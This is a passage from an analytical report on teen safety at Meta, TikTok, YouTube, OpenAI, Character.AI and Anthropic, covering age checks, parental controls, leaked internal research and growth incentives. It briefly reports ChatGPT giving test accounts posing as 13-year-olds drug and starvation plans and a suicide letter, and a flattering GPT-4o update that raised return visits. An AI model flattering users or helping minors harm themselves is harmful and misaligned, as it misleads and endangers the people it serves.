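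Sattizahn (2025), a former Meta researcher, told the US Senate in written answers that the company "does not have reliable age data". He called age-triggered protections a "red herring" when Meta offered them as proof that it cared about children's safety. He is a critic of Meta, but the company had conceded part of his point in April 2025, when it said it wanted "as many teens as possible" in Teen Accounts and was starting to use AI to find those who had given an adult's birthday.

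The testers found many children whom Instagram had failed to detect. Instagram repeatedly recommended videos to the testers in which children gave their ages, some as young as six, although the minimum age is 13. Reporting such an account required going through seven steps and filling in a form on a separate website. Parents who supervised their child's account got no indication of a second account on the same phone.

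### ChatGPT's parental controls and age prediction

Chatbot makers face the same problem, and many teenagers already use their products. Ortutay (2026), in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens, promising a more age-appropriate chatbot*, cites a 2025 survey by Common Sense Media, a group that studies children's use of media. The survey found that more than 70% of US teenagers had used chatbots for companionship and half used AI companions regularly. The second figure is more relevant here because the first includes teenagers who had tried a companion only once. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has described emotional over-reliance on the technology as a "really common thing" among young people.

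Ortutay reports that in an early test of ChatGPT in 2025, researchers from a watchdog group posed as vulnerable 13-year-olds. ChatGPT usually warned them against risky behaviour, but then gave them detailed plans for taking drugs or eating dangerously little. It would also write a suicide letter to their parents if asked.

OpenAI introduced parental controls and later added age prediction. Parents who link their account to their child's can set hours when the child can't use ChatGPT and change some other settings. OpenAI also alerts them in a limited number of high-risk situations, but doesn't let them read the conversations. The controls may help families who set them up, but they don't cover teenagers whose parents don't link the accounts. Instagram's supervision tools had the same weakness before Teen Accounts.

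Age prediction doesn't depend on parents. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) announced the feature's launch in ChatGPT that January. According to the help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT*, the system considers the general topics people discuss, the times of day they use ChatGPT, how they use their account and how long they have had it. It can place people in the teenage version even if they gave an adult's date of birth, so OpenAI relies less on users' honesty than Instagram did.

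In August 2026 OpenAI gave its version of ChatGPT for teenagers a name and more features. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the company automatically moves users to this version if they give an age of 13 to 17 or if it estimates that they are under 18. The model shouldn't use romantic language with them, encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. A teenager who seems to be using it to avoid homework may get a reminder and a suggestion to work through the problem step by step.

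OpenAI's age-prediction system classified about 12% of minors as adults, according to The Decoder's summary of a *Wall Street Journal* report. About 100 million under-18s were using ChatGPT each week, so that error rate would leave some 12 million of them with the adult version. OpenAI may have improved the system since. The company acknowledges on its help page that age prediction is "not perfect", but doesn't give an error rate.

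The system also mistakes some adults for teenagers. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* described adults who were placed in the teenage version and had to prove their age to an outside company, in some cases with an official ID or a selfie video. OpenAI could catch more teenagers by requiring stronger evidence before it treats someone as an adult, but it would then misclassify more adults. If a chatbot had 900 million adult users, misclassifying 5% of them would affect 45 million people.

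OpenAI had promised to use the under-18 version when it was unsure of a user's age, but the company decides how much doubt counts as unsure. It also shows no ads to people it believes are minors, so it could lose some revenue and goodwill with every adult it misclassifies as a minor.

If the system moves a teenager to an adult account by mistake, only the teenager, not a parent, can verify their age and restore the protections, according to OpenAI's *What changes when a ChatGPT user turns 18*. A 16-year-old who likes the adult version has little reason to do so.

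Age-check errors would matter more if the adult version became more permissive. In October 2025 Altman proposed letting adults use ChatGPT for erotica, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's adult mode reportedly won't generate pornographic audio, images or video*. OpenAI's well-being advisers unanimously opposed the plan in January 2026, The Decoder reports, and the company later postponed the launch indefinitely but said it still intended to go ahead. OpenAI did hold back a feature that would probably have been popular, but we can't tell how much of that was due to its advisers and how much to the unreliable age checks.

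OpenAI has also begun publishing tests of how its models handle conversations with under-18s about difficult subjects such as self-harm and eating disorders. According to Fairplay, Meta mostly pointed to how many safety tools it had launched. OpenAI's tests are more useful because they check whether a protection works. But they only cover teenagers the system has recognised as under 18, and a teenager it mistakes for an adult gets a different version of the chatbot.

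### Character.AI's simpler rule

Character.AI announced that it would end open-ended chat for under-18s, the kind of rule that had held up best on Instagram. The company doesn't have to judge whether each reply is suitable for a 15-year-old if 15-year-olds can't have the conversation. It was also giving up a whole group of customers for its main product, which goes well beyond anything in Instagram's Teen Accounts.

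The rule depends almost entirely on age checks. If Character.AI missed teenagers as often as ChatGPT reportedly did, about one in eight would still be chatting, and Character.AI would treat them as adults.

Teenagers whom a company did identify and ban might also go elsewhere. Meta's *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026) argues that "when teens are restricted on one app, they simply move to another". Meta had an interest in saying so, because it was urging TikTok and YouTube to accept the same limits, but the argument seems at least as likely to apply to a teenager who is attached to a chatbot. Even if one company's ban kept out every teenager, many of its former users could therefore end up using a less careful competitor's chatbot.

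### Meta's own chatbots

Meta has promised to protect teenagers both on Instagram and in its chatbots, so it offers the closest comparison between the two industries. In August 2025, Horwitz reported for Reuters on an internal Meta document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". Its more than 200 pages defined which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training Meta's models.

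Meta's standards made it acceptable to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They prohibited describing sexual actions to a child during role-play, according to *Meta, OpenAI Reinforce Guardrails*. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the standards.

Meta confirmed that the document was authentic. After Reuters asked about the passages on romantic role-play with children, Meta removed them and said they did not fit its broader policies. According to the document, its standards didn't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" replies. A minimum standard is different from a goal, but one would expect even a minimum standard to ban a chatbot from flirting with a child.

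This happened less than a year after Meta launched Teen Accounts to reassure parents. On Instagram, the company had mostly made reasonable promises but failed to keep them. In this case, the rule itself was the problem, and better age checks wouldn't have helped because the passage was explicitly about children.

A company can at least change a written rule quickly. Meta deleted the passages within weeks of hearing from Reuters, whereas an adult could still get around its messaging restriction four years after the company announced it. But deleting the passages doesn't retrain a model built while they were in force.

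The correction also depended on a leak. Senator Edward Markey, who first wrote to Zuckerberg about Meta's chatbots in 2023, wrote again in September 2025 to complain that Meta had not revised the rules until Reuters exposed them. Meta's account of when it removed the passages largely supports his complaint. The company then announced new rules for teenagers' use of its chatbots.

By October 2026 Meta was extending parental supervision to its Meta AI app. MediaPost's *Meta Expands AI Parental Supervision Tools Amid Mounting Safety Concerns* (2026) says the tools are available worldwide and let parents monitor and restrict their teenagers' activity. *Meta adds parental oversight to Meta AI app* (Hutchinson, 2026) says parents can see the topics their children ask about but not the conversations. This is a reasonable compromise between safety and privacy if the list of topics is accurate.

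Meta said parents would be able to see the topics their teenagers were looking at on Instagram. Fairplay found that parents saw only topics the teenager had picked from a list, even while Instagram was recommending violent and self-harm videos to the same account. Outsiders could test the chatbot version of this feature in much the same way. They could link a parent's account to one for a fictional teenager, bring up self-harm from the teenager's account over several days, and check what the parent sees.

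## What companies' own research found and how it became public

Outsiders can test a parental control with fake accounts, but they can't use those accounts to learn whether months of using a product leave people lonelier or more anxious. The companies are much better able to find out because they know how much each person uses the product, can survey thousands of users, and can compare random groups. They also choose what to ask and who sees the results.

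### The Instagram slides

In September 2021, The Wall Street Journal (2021) published findings from the internal research that Frances Haugen had copied. The best-known finding came from a 2019 slide on which Instagram's researchers wrote, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." Read on its own, the sentence seems to describe a third of all teenage girls on Instagram.

Facebook then released the slides with its own notes beside them, as Facebook's *Instagram Teen Annotated Research Deck 1*. The notes explain how the survey worked:

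- It asked people whether they had experienced each of six randomly chosen problems in the past 30 days, on Instagram or anywhere else.
- Anyone who answered yes at least once got follow-up questions about one of those problems.
- One question asked whether Instagram had made it a lot better, a little better, a little worse or a lot worse, or had made no difference.

The survey reached 22,410 people, but fewer than 150 teenage girls across six countries answered the questions about body image. Raychoudhury (2021) reported in *What Our Research Really Says About Teen Well-Being and Instagram* that 22% of these girls said Instagram had made the problem better and 45.5% said it had made no difference, which leaves 32.5% who said it had made the problem worse.

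The most famous finding in the leak is based on the answers of fewer than 50 girls. Even with a random sample of 150, the true figure could easily be anywhere from 25% to 40%, and this sample wasn't random. Girls who answered "worse" outnumbered those who answered "better" by at most about 16, a gap that could be due to chance.

Raychoudhury, then Facebook's head of research, was right that the finding applied only to girls who already had body image problems. On the other 11 issues listed on the slide, more girls said Instagram had helped than said it had hurt. But Facebook wrote in its notes that the method was unfit for judging cause and effect, so the survey couldn't show whether Instagram had helped or harmed girls.

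Instagram's researchers and Raychoudhury gave different impressions of nearly the same result from another survey, of about 2,600 American and British teenagers. The researchers reported that one in five teenagers said the app made them feel worse about themselves. Raychoudhury wrote that eight in ten American teenagers said it made them feel better or had no effect. Instagram has so many teenage users that one in five is a great many people.

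Some of Meta's larger surveys also support the concern about body image. According to the school districts' brief from Lieff Cabraser, Meta surveyed more than 50,000 users and found that 34% of teenage girls felt a lot of pressure or extreme pressure to look perfect on Instagram, and 48% often or always compared their appearance with other people's. These answers don't prove that Instagram caused the pressure, but the survey included far more people than the research behind the one-in-three slide.

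The researchers resented how Facebook handled the release. In its notes, Facebook called the causal language in one of their headings "myopic". One researcher complained privately that the company was "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent", according to Lieff Cabraser. An Instagram research leader had earlier recommended warning people about the product's psychological effects, such as how other people's "highlight reel" changes the way they see themselves. The districts' lawyers say Meta never gave that warning. Facebook says it used the research to develop well-being guides and other support for users.

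### Béjar's survey of bad experiences

Instagram also ran two surveys in 2019 about people's negative experiences on the app, and teenagers reported significantly more than adults in 11 of 18 categories, Lieff Cabraser says. Arturo Béjar, the engineer who later tested Instagram's teen protections, worked on a larger survey in 2021. Staff called it BEEF, short for "Bad Experiences and Encounters Framework".

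Béjar told the US Senate in 2023 that about one in eight users aged 13 to 15 in the survey reported receiving unwanted sexual advances on Instagram in the previous seven days. He had emailed results to Zuckerberg in October 2021 and said he never got a reply.

Meta's published safety figures looked much better because they measured the share of views that went to posts breaking its rules. Both kinds of figure can be accurate. Suppose a girl sees 200 posts a day, or 1,400 a week, and one view in 2,000 is of a bullying post. Meta could report that only 0.05% of views involve bullying, yet she would have about a 50% chance of seeing some in a given week. View counts also provide little information about private messages, where strangers are likely to make advances. Meta replied to Béjar that the two methods measure different things and that it acts on both. That is correct, but it had regularly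 published only the more reassuring figures.

Mosseri, the head of Instagram, testified at a trial in Los Angeles in February 2026 that he had never read the whole survey, according to the campaign group Tech Oversight (2026). A researcher had suggested that Meta deleted some of the data, but Mosseri said the researcher was mistaken and that Meta still had BEEF data. The group replied that Meta could have kept some of the data and deleted the rest, which is true but doesn't show that anyone deleted it.

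At a trial in Oakland that August, Béjar said Zuckerberg had created a culture that made it "practically impossible" to deliver features that addressed these problems, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026).

### Project Mercury

In late 2019 Meta's researchers designed an experiment, code-named Project Mercury, that could show whether the company's products caused harm, which neither survey could do. They planned to ask a random group of people to give up Facebook and Instagram for a month and compare them with people who carried on as usual. The measurement company Nielsen would help, and the researchers would combine surveys with records of what people did on the apps and on their phones. According to Lieff Cabraser, the researchers called the design "of much higher quality" than outside research.

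In pilot tests, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison. Meta then ended the project, explaining internally that news coverage critical of the company had biased people's answers. Nick Clegg, who led Meta's policy work, asked whether it was "really possible" to attribute the whole effect to news coverage. One researcher insisted that the study showed a causal effect on social comparison. Another employee worried that if the results leaked, Meta would look like the tobacco companies, "knowing cigs were bad and then keeping that info to themselves".

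The public learned of this in November 2025, when the districts' lawyers filed a less redacted version of their brief. Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company had stopped the study because its method was flawed, and that the lawyers had relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", according to a Reuters story republished by Carrier Management (2025).

Meta's concern about bias was reasonable. People who quit Facebook know they have quit, and if they have read that Facebook makes people miserable, they may expect to feel better and report that they do. But every experiment of this kind has that weakness, and Meta's researchers must have known it when they chose the design. They could have tested whether the effect was larger among people who had followed the bad press, or checked phone records to see whether people slept more. Because Meta ended the project instead, it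 could not tell whether the pilot's finding was right.

The pilot is still weak evidence. It covered one week, and the brief doesn't give the number of participants or the size of the improvement.

The lawyers also accuse Meta of lying to Congress. In December 2020 a senator asked in writing whether Facebook could determine if increased use among teenage girls was correlated with signs of depression, and the company answered "No." The pilot compared people who had stopped using Facebook with those who hadn't, and the brief doesn't describe it as a study of teenage girls, so Meta may be able to defend its answer as literally true. But the senator would surely have wanted to know about the experiment, which Meta had stopped that year.

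### TikTok's findings on compulsive use

TikTok's safety staff wrote in 2021 that "compulsive usage on TikTok is rampant" and that people needed better tools to manage it. They linked compulsive use to increased anxiety, weaker memory and less empathy. According to Allyn and colleagues, the staff also knew that it interfered with sleep, work, school and time with loved ones. TikTok had a commercial reason to care too, because the belief that the app was addictive put people off it more than anything else, according to the company's surveys.

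These documents show what TikTok's staff believed, but not how much of it they had measured. Staff wrote that compulsive use "correlates with" these problems, but that could be because anxious people watch more videos. Some of the evidence came from published studies of social media in general. TikTok's most specific data, such as the share of 13- to 15-year-olds who were active between midnight and 5am, are still blacked out in the public version of the brief.

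Kentucky's lawyers overstated TikTok's finding that people formed a habit after about 260 videos. The state multiplied 260 by eight seconds, the length of a very short video, and concluded that an average user was likely to become addicted "in under 35 minutes". But according to Lieff Cabraser, TikTok's figure was 260 videos over a person's first week, and the company called this the "habit moment", when use becomes automatic. At 30 seconds each, 260 videos would take more than two hours to watch. It is troubling that a company calculated this figure, but the figure doesn't show that TikTok addicts people in half an hour.

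### YouTube's documents

Jurors at the Los Angeles trial saw internal messages in which people at Meta and Google acknowledged that their products were addictive, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams (2026). The jury later found both companies negligent.

The school districts' brief gives more detail about YouTube. In a 2016 presentation to executives, the team behind the main app said it aspired to make something "addictive" that would bring people back more and more often. Two years later, in a presentation on digital well-being called "Double Rainbow", employees listed poor sleep, isolation, depression, anxiety and body image problems among YouTube's possible effects, and wrote that YouTube was "designed around increasing users' engagement, not maintaining user's intention". A later version estimated that 10% of users aged 13 to 24 habitually watched for two hours a day.

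Lieff Cabraser presents all this as proof of what YouTube knew, but much of it came from reviews of other people's research, and listing depression as a risk is different from finding that YouTube causes it.

YouTube did act on some of its research. In 2015 it introduced autoplay, switched on by default to increase watch time. Autoplay soon accounted for 16% of viewing on computers. Staff later recognised that it led some people to watch longer than they meant to and lose sleep. In 2021 YouTube turned it off by default for 13- to 17-year-olds, although this only applied to those who were logged in and had given their real age.

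That same year, outside experts warned YouTube that some videos, such as those comparing people's bodies, could do harm through repetition even if each was harmless alone. A person who watched a video with a lot of social comparison had a 45% chance of being recommended two similar ones. The experts thought three in one session was too many. In 2022 staff presented Project VIBE ("Volume Impacts Well Being"), a plan to identify such videos and spread them out. In November 2023 YouTube announced limits on repeated recommendations of such videos to American teenagers.

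YouTube's head of mental health suggested that teenagers would be at greater risk without VIBE, and that an A/B test was therefore "likely unethical". The districts' lawyers treat the remark as an admission that YouTube had exposed children to that risk for years. Researchers do face a real problem here, because they can't comfortably assign teenagers to something they suspect is harmful. But YouTube could have introduced VIBE in some places before others and compared them, without withholding it from anyone for long.

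### Does social media make people unhappier?

Company documents can't settle whether social media use harms well-being, and outside researchers disagree. Hall (2024), in *Ten Myths About the Effect of Social Media Use on Well-Being*, argues that the average effect is negligible. He cites an analysis of 226 studies, with more than 275,000 participants, that found a correlation of 0.01 between social media use and well-being, which is practically zero. In a review of 20 experiments on digital breaks, mostly involving social media, the majority found no effect or mixed effects. Hall also cites long-term studies in which people's well-being fell first and their social media use rose afterwards.

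He is also sceptical of research on "addiction", because many questionnaires count distress as a symptom, which builds in a link between addiction and poor mental health. The same caution applies to some of the companies' figures. In a survey of 30,000 adults and 30,000 teenagers, Meta found that people who felt less control over their use also reported more interference with their lives, but those two complaints overlap.

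Haidt and Rausch (2026) reach the opposite conclusion in *Social media is harming adolescents*, using seven lines of evidence. The first three concern direct harm to adolescents, and the other four link social media to anxiety and depression. In *Mountains of Evidence*, their summary on After Babel, they add that cutting down on social media improves mental health.

The two sides disagree partly because they ask different questions. Hall studies ordinary use by the average person and explicitly leaves out crimes committed through social media. Haidt and Rausch ask whether the product is reasonably safe for children. If a stranger sends sexual messages to one girl in a class of thirty, the class's average life satisfaction may hardly change, but few parents would consider the product safe.

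Large randomised experiments find that taking a break from social media slightly improves well-being. In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid people to leave Facebook for four weeks and found that their well-being improved by about 0.09 standard deviations. Before the 2020 US election, Allcott worked with other academics and Meta researchers on a much larger experiment with about 35,000 adults. Some left Facebook or Instagram for six weeks, while the comparison group left for one week.

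Emotional state improved by 0.06 standard deviations among those who left Facebook and 0.04 among those who left Instagram. An effect of 0.06 would move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 52nd. The improvement from leaving Instagram was concentrated among women under 25. The experiment included no one under 18, so its results don't show what would happen to a 14-year-old.

This was a larger version of the experiment Meta had abandoned, and Meta took part in it that same year. The results suggest that Mercury's pilot was probably right about the direction of the effect, though the average effect is small.

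In *Social Media and Mental Health* (2022), Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin studied Facebook's arrival at American colleges, which it reached at different times between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. Few students had read anything bad about Facebook by then, so bad press can't easily explain the decline. But Facebook in 2004 had no endless feed of recommended videos, so the result may not apply to the current product.

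### Who chose the documents

The exhibits in the districts' brief are numbered past 1,100, but the lawyers chose which sentences to quote from them. After Babel reports that Haidt and Rausch have catalogued 31 internal Meta studies that became public through leaks and lawsuits. Nobody outside Meta knows how many other studies the company ran.

If a company ran 200 experiments on a harmless product, using the usual statistical threshold, about five would wrongly suggest harm (2.5% of 200). An opponent who published only those five could make the product look dangerous without misquoting anyone. Meta's findings on body image and unwanted contact recur across several surveys, so they are harder to dismiss as chance results than Mercury's single pilot.

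Seeing more of a document can weaken or strengthen the case against a company. The full survey method made the one-in-three finding much weaker, while the longer extract about TikTok's time limit confirmed that the company wanted more daily users. The companies have the missing context and could publish it. Stone said Meta objected to unsealing too many documents at once, not to all unsealing.

### What the companies learned from the leaks

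A Meta data analyst told a Tennessee jury in August 2026 that the company should keep its user research private because he had seen during a leak how others could misinterpret it, according to Law360's *Meta Should Keep Research Internal, Data Whiz Tells Jury*. The treatment of the one-in-three slide makes his concern understandable. But Facebook hadn't published the survey's limitations before the leak, so reporters had only a slide headline written for colleagues.

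The leaks seem to have made Meta's staff more careful about what they wrote down. In 2023, after a legal issue had reached its senior leadership, Meta began a study that followed 4,000 American teenagers over a school year. One employee objected to the study's acronym, MYST, because a catchy name would sound "more interesting when/if it leaks", according to Lieff Cabraser. Early results showed that 28% of the teenagers had trouble controlling their use. The districts' lawyers say Meta never released these results.

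Caution may also have limited what executives saw. MLex (2026) reports that in a 2023 chat shown to the Oakland jury, Instagram employees complained that company lawyers had blacked out critical teen-safety information in material going to Mosseri, the head of Instagram. The chat gives only the employees' side, and the lawyers may have had legitimate reasons. But if the complaint is accurate, Mosseri was making decisions about teenagers without information his own staff considered critical.

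George Volichenko, the data scientist who had argued for making break reminders the default, told the same jury that he quit after deciding that his team existed partly to protect Meta from lawsuits (MLex, 2026). In Tennessee, another former researcher accused Meta of suppressing and interfering with research (Yuan, 2026, *Former researcher accuses Meta of suppressing findings, Tennessee jury hears*).

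Companies don't need a leak to learn that regulators may ask for the information they collect about users. In June 2018, three years before Haugen's disclosures, the video app Musical.ly was about to become TikTok when an employee proposed asking users about their level of education. A co-founder rejected the idea because the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces children's privacy law, might ask for the results. The company could then keep saying that it didn't collect such information.

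Punishing companies for what their researchers find still risks discouraging the research. Carrier Management notes that the districts' allegations against Meta are more detailed than those against its competitors, and one reason may be that Meta studied its users more. A company that never ran a survey like Béjar's would have had no such results to leak. The lawsuits mostly attack the gap between what companies knew and what they told the public. A company can close that gap by publishing more or by doing less research, which is cheaper unless someone requires the research.

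### What chatbot makers have published

So far, chatbot makers have voluntarily released much of what the public knows about their research. The most ambitious study was a four-week trial in 2025 by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues describe it in the MIT team's paper, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They randomly assigned 981 people to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice, and to talk about personal matters, impersonal ones or whatever they liked.

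ChatGPT's voices at first seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. Personal conversations slightly increased loneliness but tended to produce less emotional dependence than open-ended ones. Most clearly, people who used ChatGPT more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable with other people.

That pattern doesn't show that ChatGPT made them lonely. The researchers randomised how people talked to ChatGPT but not how much, so someone having a lonely month may just have used it more. The study also had no group that went without a chatbot. Hall finds the same uncertainty in much of the research on social media, and an experiment like Mercury is the way to resolve it.

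In October 2025, OpenAI published *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, which estimated that in a typical week about 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. With 800 million weekly users, that comes to about 560,000 people in the first group and 1.2 million in each of the others. The groups may overlap.

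OpenAI acknowledged that small errors can easily distort estimates of rare events. If 15 users in every 10,000 really are strongly attached, and OpenAI's software finds all of them but wrongly flags ten others, it would count 25. That is two-thirds too many, even though the software is wrong about only one user in a thousand. The categories are also hard to apply. When clinicians judged whether ChatGPT's replies were acceptable, they agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

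OpenAI connected the numbers to a decision, saying it would add emotional reliance to the standard safety tests it runs before releasing a model. Facebook's 2017 review of research on well-being contained no such commitment.

Anthropic's *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of a sample of about 4.5 million conversations as emotional. Companionship and role-play together made up less than 0.5%. People tended to sound slightly more positive by the end of the emotional conversations, though Anthropic cautioned that this didn't establish a lasting benefit. The percentages count conversations, not people, so they can't be compared directly with OpenAI's. The later study by Sharma and colleagues, on chats in which users lost some of their independence, had results on user ratings that were less comfortable for Anthropic.

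| Study | Who chose the measures | What the public got | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and MIT trial, 2025 | Researchers at both, using mostly established questionnaires | Papers with methods and results | The design and reasoning, or a repeat with new volunteers |
| OpenAI's distress estimates, 2025 | OpenAI, advised by clinicians | Percentages and short definitions | Very little, because the conversations are private |
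| Anthropic's study of emotional use, 2025 | Anthropic | Totals, categories and a description of the method | The method, but not how it sorted real chats |
| Anthropic's study of lost independence, 2026 | A team led by Anthropic researchers | A paper with definitions and rates | The definitions and reasoning, but not the chats |

Privacy is a good reason not to publish people's conversations, but without them outsiders can't tell whether a company tried several definitions of "attachment" and reported the one with the lowest rate. Companies could reduce this doubt by publishing their definitions before counting, or by letting independent researchers run the count on company computers and take away only the totals.

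OpenAI and Anthropic have made a better start than the social media platforms did. Facebook's early research suited its business, whereas OpenAI helped publish a study linking heavy use of its own product to loneliness, and Anthropic published evidence against relying on its own users' ratings. But neither company has yet faced years of litigation over such findings, and Facebook was also publishing research on well-being before its slides leaked.

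Outside researchers could run the missing experiment themselves by paying heavy chatbot users to stop for a month. Allcott's team ran its first Facebook study without the company's help by paying people to leave. Researchers would need a company's cooperation to find the people most attached to its chatbot, because only the company can identify them.

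## How revenue and competition act on a commitment

Instagram's well-being team knew that hardly any teenagers used the app's break reminders and proposed switching them on automatically, but managers refused. A company can know what would help its users and still not do it if no one is willing to accept the effect on growth.

### How a growth target reaches a product team

Investors value a company by the profits they expect from it, and an advertising platform earns more when people use it more. Briefly's *Zuckerberg testifies in landmark social media addiction trial* describes a 2015 email in which Zuckerberg gave a 12% increase in time spent on the platform as his goal for 2016. Other things being equal, an increase of that size would raise revenue by about 12%.

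Ruwitch (2026) reports in *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* that a lawyer for the states suing Meta quoted a 2016 email in which the "overall company goal" for Instagram was "teen time spent". Meta denies the states' allegations.

Executives divide a goal for increasing use among teams. As an invented example, suppose Instagram wants daily use to rise by 1% in half a year, and one team finds that turning off autoplay after midnight would lower it by 0.3%. Releasing the change would cancel nearly a third of the planned increase, so the team has to ask a senior manager for an exception. The manager can delay the change by asking for another test, or weaken it by making it a setting that people have to turn on themselves, without ever saying that growth matters more than sleep.

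The known refusals fit this pattern. Instagram's managers cited "core metrics" when they rejected automatic break reminders, and Zuckerberg was willing to extend a fix for false and divisive posts only if it didn't materially lower Facebook's engagement score.

The manager making such a decision also has better evidence of the loss to the company than of the benefit to users. A two-week test on millions of people can measure lost visits precisely, but the benefit to users may be real and still be too small or too slow to appear in the same test.

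### Did Meta stop setting targets for time?

In a deposition for a New Mexico case, Zuckerberg conceded that time spent had been "one of the major engagement goals" but said that Meta had focused on other measures since sometime in 2017, Fortune (2026) reported. He told the Los Angeles jury that he no longer wanted teams to have specific goals for time spent.

Mark Lanier, the lawyer for the young woman suing Meta, showed jurors internal "milestones" in which daily use of Instagram rose from 40 minutes per user in 2023 to 46 minutes in 2026. According to Daily Journal's *Zuckerberg defends Instagram policies in first bellwether social media addiction trial* (2026), Zuckerberg called time spent a "proxy" for whether people find the app valuable, reasoning that people do more of what is useful to them. Lanier asked whether people might also do more of something because they were addicted. Zuckerberg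 agreed that this could be true but didn't think it applied to Instagram.

Zuckerberg may well be right that teams no longer have quotas for time spent. A milestone may be only a forecast, and California Insider's *Meta Chief Zuckerberg Testifies in High-Stakes Social Media Addiction Trial* reports that most of the internal documents about time spent dated from 2017 or 2018. But the company still tracked time spent, expected it to rise and presented increases to investors as good news. A team whose feature lowered it would probably have had to justify the drop.

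Zuckerberg also told the jury that teenagers bring in less than 1% of Meta's advertising revenue. With revenue of about $200 billion a year, 1% is roughly $2 billion. That figure leaves out what teenagers may bring in as adults, so protecting them could cost Meta more than it suggests. Ruwitch describes an internal Meta study called "Long Term Retention: The Young Ones Are The Best Ones", which, according to the states, found that people who start younger are more likely to remain and to generate revenue. A 2020 document showed that 11-year-olds, who are below Facebook's minimum age of 13, were four times as likely as older users to keep coming back to Facebook, according to Michigan Public's *Zuckerberg grilled about Meta's strategy to target 'teens' and 'tweens'* (2026).

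A company that loses a 14-year-old user also loses perhaps decades of that person's use as an adult, so protecting teenagers costs it far more than this year's revenue from them suggests.

### TikTok and the return of short video

In early 2018, Facebook was showing people fewer viral videos because watching them passively seemed to do people little good. Then TikTok grew popular by offering an endless supply of short videos, mostly from strangers. Instagram launched its own version, Reels, in August 2020.

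Reels was bad for Meta's revenue at first. In February 2022, Meta told investors that people were moving to Reels from parts of its apps that earned more, and that competition for their time was increasing. Facebook's number of daily users worldwide had just fallen for the first time. Meta's shares lost 26% of their value in a day, but the company kept promoting Reels.

Meta could clearly tolerate a loss of income when it expected a product to keep users from leaving. A well-being feature is harder to justify, because the users it helps may spend their time elsewhere. Competition also changed which choices seemed reasonable. Harris had warned in 2013 that a company that competed less hard for attention would lose users to its rivals if it acted alone, and by 2022 Meta's managers could point to a rival that was taking its users.

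### Decisions that went the other way

Companies sometimes put well-being ahead of growth. Facebook eventually gave "angry" reactions no weight in its ranking, though this turned out not to reduce activity. YouTube's decision to turn off autoplay for logged-in teenagers is the better example of restraint, since autoplay existed to increase watch time.

Zuckerberg's decision on beauty filters is harder to classify. Meta had temporarily stopped offering Instagram filters that imitated plastic surgery, and experts it hired said such filters contributed to girls' body-image problems. Zuckerberg called removing them "paternalistic", according to the public radio station WYSU (2026). Instagram eventually allowed the filters but didn't recommend them, which he described as a balance between well-being and free expression.

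That compromise may have done some good, because many people use whatever an app shows them, but it also left the filters available to the teenagers most likely to look for them. Zuckerberg cited freedom of expression as his reason, so his decision is weaker evidence of growth pressure than the refusal to make break reminders automatic.

### Why a subscription could be different

Chatbot makers can argue, as Facebook never could, that they would lose money by encouraging their heaviest users to chat for longer. Every reply takes computing power, while a subscriber pays the same amount each month. Suppose a subscription costs $8 and each reply costs the company one cent. Someone who sends 200 messages a month leaves the company $6, while someone who sends 1,000 costs it $2 more than they pay.

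According to *ChatGPT Shows Ads*, OpenAI took in $20 billion in 2025 and used computing power estimated to have cost more than $9 billion. Some of that computing power would have gone to research and training, but answering a billion people's questions is plainly much more expensive than showing them one another's photos.

What customers pay for also affects a chatbot maker's incentives. OpenAI argued in August 2025 that people whom ChatGPT helps will subscribe "for the long haul". A business that buys a chatbot to check contracts wants them checked without its lawyers spending hours talking to it.

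This argument works well against a goal of maximising minutes, but less well against a goal of bringing people back, because people cancel subscriptions they don't use. By this reasoning, the ideal customer sends a few short messages every day and would feel lost without them. Message limits can also turn dependence into income, since a person who feels unable to stop has a strong reason to buy a plan with a higher limit.

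Some of OpenAI's customers are developers who build their own products on its models and pay by usage rather than a flat price, so OpenAI earns more when those products keep people talking. This became an issue in 2020, when Replika, an app for creating chatbot friends, was using OpenAI's technology. Many Replika users fell in love with their companions, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a *New York Times* investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Some of OpenAI's staff thought the arrangement was risky, while others thought adults should be free to do as they liked. OpenAI and Replika stopped working together, and in 2021 OpenAI banned developers from using its tools for adult content.

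### OpenAI's targets in 2025

OpenAI began systematically measuring ChatGPT's use in early 2023, a few months after launching it. Nick Turley, who now runs ChatGPT, told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company hired an audience-measurement firm to track how often people used it each hour, day, week and month. Colleagues who were used to judging their work by its technical quality asked why usage mattered.

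By April 2025 the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. In testing, the flattering GPT-4o update released that month made people more likely to return each day, according to four employees. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI restored a March version that Altman's comments suggested was also too sycophantic. The company didn't want to lose the March version's gains in maths, science and coding. A less validating model, GPT-5, became the default only in August.

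GPT-5 was safer than GPT-4o. Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford University found it better at detecting mental health problems, though it could still miss harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. But some users found it cold and felt they had lost a friend.

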